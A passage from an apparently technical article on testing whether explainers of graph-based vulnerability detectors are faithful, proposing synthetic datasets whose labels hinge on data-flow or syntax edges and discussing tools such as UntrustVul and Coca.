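Patches, slices and crashes identify lines of code. In `f`, six edges of four types lead into the `memcpy` line, so an explainer that marks this line gets the same credit whichever edge it scored highest. None of these comparisons can show whether an explainer is right to give data-flow edges 40 per cent of the attribution.

Recording the edges that a slicing tool follows would not solve the problem, because the tool follows only dependence edges. Syntax edges could then never count as correct, and an explainer with a built-in preference for data flow would score well whichever detector it explained.

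A better test would use programs generated so that their labels depend on data flow. The function `f` offers a simple design, in which the check and the copy can each use either length, `n` or `m`.

| Variable in the check | Variable in the copy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `n` | `n` | safe |
| `m` | `m` | safe |
| `n` | `m` | vulnerable |
| `m` | `n` | vulnerable |

Each name appears equally often in each position in safe and vulnerable functions, so neither position reveals the label by itself. The syntax trees have the same shape, and so do the control-flow graphs. A network could still compare the two names, so the generator should remove them from the nodes. The difference then lies in two data-flow edges, which a correct attribution should identify. These edges start at the same parameter in safe functions and at different parameters in vulnerable ones.

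The pitfalls that Faber and colleagues describe can affect even this small design. If messages travel only from a variable's source to its uses, and both parameters look alike, the comparison and the call receive the same messages in all four versions, so the network can't learn the task. Adding reversed edges, as BGNN4VD does, solves this because a parameter with two uses then receives two messages. The network might also learn to recognise only the safe pattern and label everything else vulnerable, so the test should include explanations of both labels.

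Each function should contain many unrelated edges of every type. For example, if a function has 2 correct data-flow edges and 20 unrelated ones, an explainer that marks every data-flow edge would be right about only 2 of the 22.

In a second dataset, the label should depend on syntax. The expressions `(n + 1) * 2` and `n + (1 * 2)` contain the same variables, numbers and operators, but their syntax edges connect them differently. If data-flow edges join whole statements, nothing else in the graph changes. Trustworthy edge-type totals should be larger for data flow on the first dataset and for syntax on the second. Totals that barely change would reflect the explainer or the make-up of the graph.

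Before scoring any explainer, the analyst should check that the network uses the planted edges, for instance by moving the start of one edge to the other parameter to see whether the predicted label changes. An explainer that failed on graphs this simple would be hard to trust on ReVeal, though passing would not guarantee that it works on large, real functions.

### Acting on a mismatch

A mismatch can be useful even when its cause is uncertain. UntrustVul, a tool for checking the alerts of vulnerability detectors, treats an alert as doubtful if the lines the explainer marked neither resemble known vulnerable code nor affect lines that do. A developer can then examine that alert more carefully. However, if the explainer marked the wrong lines, the tool may treat a sound prediction as doubtful.

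Coca retrains the detector itself on rewritten copies of the same functions, so that changes of name or layout affect it less, and then looks for the statements behind each prediction. If these statements match the bug better than they did before retraining, the detector has probably improved, though an analyst should confirm this on projects the detector has not seen.

Changing the explainer to get a better match is riskier. Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient methods could mark some nodes in advance as likely to be relevant to a vulnerability. This would probably increase the overlap with slices even if the detector didn't use those nodes.

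Explanations written by a language model are the extreme case. Given the faulty version of `f`, a language model can explain that the check limits `m` while the copy uses `n`, and a programmer can confirm that this is true. But if the language model was given only the code and the alert, its explanation would be the same whatever the detector had used, so the programmer's approval would be evidence about the code but not about the detector.
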